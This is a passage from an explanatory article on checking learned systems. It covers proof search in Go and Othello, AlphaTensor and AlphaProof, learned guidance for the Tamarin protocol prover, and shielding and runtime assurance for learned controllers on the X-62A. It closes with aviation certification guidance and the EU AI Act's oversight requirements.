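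Later changes made the solver faster. Continuing to train the network on the positions being examined cut the computing time on a set of hard problems by more than three quarters. With a table of seki patterns, in which neither side can safely attack the other, the solver took 482 seconds to solve a position it had previously failed to solve in a day. On more typical positions, the table saved only 10% to 20%.

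A bad prediction by the network makes the search longer but cannot turn a loss into a proved win, because only the exact methods can mark a position as won. Edax's evaluation had the same limited role in the Othello proof. Users still have to trust the code of the exact methods.

### Checked algorithms and theorems

Multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, normally takes four multiplications: ac, bd, ad and bc. Three are enough, because

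(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc

Anyone can confirm this by expanding the brackets, without knowing how its discoverer thought of it.

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built from AlphaZero and published in 2022, looks for similar shortcuts in multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. It treats the search as a one-player game. Each move adds a multiplication to the method, and the game ends when the products are enough to calculate the answer. For four-by-four matrices, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications. The previous best, based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969, needed 49.

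Expanding the brackets proves that such a method is correct, but not that it uses the fewest possible multiplications. For five-by-five matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a method with 96 multiplications. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used that method to find one with 95.

AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applies AlphaZero's approach to proofs in the proof assistant Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score was at silver-medal level. AlphaProof had practised on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. People translated the contest problems by hand. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a mistranslated problem could lead to a valid proof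 of the wrong theorem.

The same issue arose in January 2026, when Harmonic's prover Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a Lean proof for number 728 on a public list of Paul Erdős's problems. Lean could confirm the proof, but not that it addressed the problem Erdős intended. His wording was ambiguous, so mathematicians had to decide which version he had most likely meant.

### Security proofs

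*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) uses an AlphaZero-style search to guide Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Tamarin models an attacker who can intercept, change and invent messages. To prove that a key stays secret, it starts from the assumption that the attacker has learned the key and splits this into cases until every case ends in a contradiction.

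Several rules usually apply at each step, and a poor choice can make the search run forever. Experts have spent months on proofs for a single protocol, much of that time writing heuristics for choosing which rule Tamarin applies next. In the new system, a network ranks the rules and estimates how far the proof is from completion, while MCTS explores the options. Tamarin carries out each step and checks the finished proof.

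The table shows how many properties each method proved for four of the 16 protocol models in the study. WPA2 protects Wi-Fi connections, 5G AKA identifies phones to a network, 5G Handover XN passes phones between base stations, and SPDM lets hardware components authenticate each other.

| Protocol | Properties | Tamarin's standard search | Learned search | Experts' heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
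| WPA2 | 85 | 43 | 73 | 75 |
| 5G AKA | 13 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| 5G Handover XN | 20 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| SPDM | 49 | 43 | 37 | 48 |

The learned search almost matched the experts on WPA2, but on SPDM it did worse than Tamarin's standard search. Expanding a single SPDM position could take up to 90 minutes, which left little time to explore. Part of the learned search's advantage elsewhere may come from longer running times, since it took 4.5 to 20 hours on these four protocols, while the standard search had a limit of two or four hours. The learned search also kept the intermediate results that experts had added to help the proofs.

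The learned search often found much shorter proofs. For another 5G protocol, the average length fell from 9,532 steps to 17 on the properties that both methods proved. People are far more likely to read and understand a 17-step proof. But Tamarin's check covers only the model of the protocol, and a real device may not follow that model.

### Why most moves have no short certificate

A certificate is evidence that is much easier to check than to find. To certify a forced checkmate in three moves, a program must give one white move for each turn and cover every black reply. If black has 35 replies each time, this makes 35² = 1,225 lines, which a computer can check almost instantly. A win in 40 moves would need about 10^60 lines. Many of these lines lead to the same positions, but chess has far too many different positions to check.

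A short rule can sometimes replace such a list, as in Nim, but nobody knows one for chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess, extended to boards of any size, is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Most computer scientists therefore doubt that every winning position on such boards has a short proof. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so the theorem doesn't rule out a short proof for it.

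Most decisions outside games lack certificates for a different reason. Expanding brackets settles whether a multiplication method works, but no calculation can settle whether a patient will benefit from an operation. Doctors may not know even afterwards, because they can't see what would have happened without the operation. They can still check part of a recommendation, such as whether a drug dose is below the legal maximum, even if they can't prove it is the best dose.

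### Shielding

When nobody can prove that an action is the best one, a program may still be able to rule out dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a way to do this for learned players:

1. Engineers write a model that states which situations are unsafe and what each action can lead to.
2. A program works backwards from the unsafe situations, much as it would build a tablebase. It finds all the situations from which some action always keeps the player out of danger.
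3. During use, a monitor checks each action the player proposes. If the action could lead outside this safe set, the monitor replaces it with one that cannot.

Suppose a vehicle is driving along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves that many cells. Braking from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so the vehicle is safe if at least that many cells are free. At speed 3 with seven free cells, the monitor would judge the options as follows:

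| Next speed | Free cells afterwards | Cells needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | Block |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Allow |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Allow |

At speed 4, a later crash would be unavoidable. Braking from a safe situation always leads to another safe one, because it uses only cells the formula has set aside. By induction, the vehicle never hits the wall, whatever the learned player proposes. The proof doesn't depend on the player's network, so it still holds if engineers retrain or replace the network.

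The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor's specification assumes a dry road. Suppose the player keeps to speed 3, which leaves four free cells, and ice then delays the brakes by one step. The monitor orders the vehicle to brake, as specified, but the vehicle covers another three cells at speed 3. It then slows to speed 2 with one cell left and hits the wall.

A shield also protects only against dangers that someone has thought of. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early was a simple shield, but it did not protect rings of stones from capture. An exact rule covering every kind of ring that might be captured would be hard to write, since judging which groups are in danger is much of the skill of Go.

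A player that avoids danger can still play badly, as Garrido Merchán's safe but aimless queen network did. In the shielding experiments, the protected players did at least as well as unprotected ones, and often learned faster. But the researchers were able to write a suitable model for those tasks.

### Runtime assurance in flight

An aircraft's position, speed and angles vary continuously, so a program can't list all the situations the aircraft may be in. Runtime assurance therefore often calculates the fallback during the flight. For example, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control, levels the wings and pulls up.

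*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a less abrupt system, Guardrails, on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments with automatic control. Guardrails simulates a fallback manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. It then finds the smallest margin h between the simulated path and any limit, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of the permitted area. If h is positive and the turn ends safely, the aircraft can still stay within its limits by making that turn.

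Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the fallback command:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · fallback, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. If β is 1, the fallback supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5 and all of it at 0, so the pilot keeps almost full control far from the limits. Singletary and colleagues cite a proof that, if the model is right, the aircraft never leaves the set of states from which the fallback is safe.

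In September 2024 Guardrails passed all 14 test points in five flights, even though the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. But even if the tests were independent trials under typical conditions, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, with 95% confidence. The case for Guardrails therefore rests mainly on the proof and its model.

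That model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. In the model, limiting the commanded acceleration to 4 g also limits the actual acceleration to 4 g. In flight, the aircraft exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because it responded to commands with a delay. A limit proved for a model can therefore fail on a real machine.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

A human flew the X-62A in the Guardrails tests, but learned pilots have also flown it. They came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that eight companies first built programs for a simulated dogfighting tournament. In August 2020 the winner, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation.

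According to DARPA's April 2024 announcement, learned programs then flew the X-62A 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. Early opponents were simulated, but later flights included dogfights against a real F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the program off, and DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

A safety pilot can do the job without understanding the network, but needs time to react. DARPA said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Aircraft approaching each other at that speed would close a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second. A person may not recognise and correct a mistake that quickly, which is a good reason to add an automatic fallback.

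*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a runtime assurance system in simulation. A network trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and the system changed the network's commands to avoid a collision. The system used a simple model to choose the new commands, and the paper tested them on a more realistic model based on flight data. This is a better test than using the same model for both, though it is still not a real flight.

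The X-62A's flights also covered a narrow range of conditions. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the aircraft doesn't combine its learned pilots with real-world sensors, and its tests leave out uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The safety pilots' record provides little evidence of how a learned pilot would behave outside that range.

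### What aviation guidance asks for

Conventional aviation standards require engineers to trace software back to written requirements. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Another standard check measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage without showing much.

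The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks instead for what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and the resulting performance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers should:

- define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the data represent them
- test the network on separate data, and estimate how far its performance could fall on new inputs
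- show that it copes with small disturbances and unusual situations
- record how they produced each version, from the raw data to the final network
- show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer doesn't make it behave worse.

Developers could meet these objectives and still miss a flaw like KataGo's. Large rings at risk of capture are so rare that a data set could look representative and contain very few of them. The developers would have to know that rings needed separate attention. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also criticises EASA for setting objectives without saying which tools and methods can meet them.

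EASA wants explanations to give engineers and investigators technical detail, and pilots timely, usable information. But *EASA Concept Paper* (Soudain, March 2024) accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box". They may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This would cover a network that proposes proofs for Tamarin to check, but not one that flies an aircraft.

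The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first version covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B, which cover failures that could destroy an aircraft or cause serious injuries. A learned pilot like those on the X-62A would therefore fall outside the first version because of both how it was trained and how much harm its failure could cause.

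As of December 2026, the standard is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives target dates of 31 December for its publication and June 2027 for a report on what reinforcement learning would require. EASA published a proposed update to its own guidance in June 2026 and took comments until August. The update covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present.

Early applications are much more modest. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, and agreed with the American regulator, the FAA, on how to show that the network meets the rules. The function has the second-lowest assurance level, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

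### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. An ordinary chess program is not one of them. Three of its articles bear directly on unexplained systems:

- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state its accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm.
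- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Article 15** requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Backup plans can provide robustness, and developers must take appropriate measures against inputs designed to make a system fail.

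None of these articles requires a mathematical proof or a complete account of a network's calculations. A developer could meet much of Article 15 with testing and a fallback. Article 14 is harder to satisfy when a system is better than its overseers, because a person who can reverse a decision may not know when to do so. EASA similarly warns in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

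These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A model on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly.

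Most of the Act does not apply directly to civil aviation, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose in November 2025.
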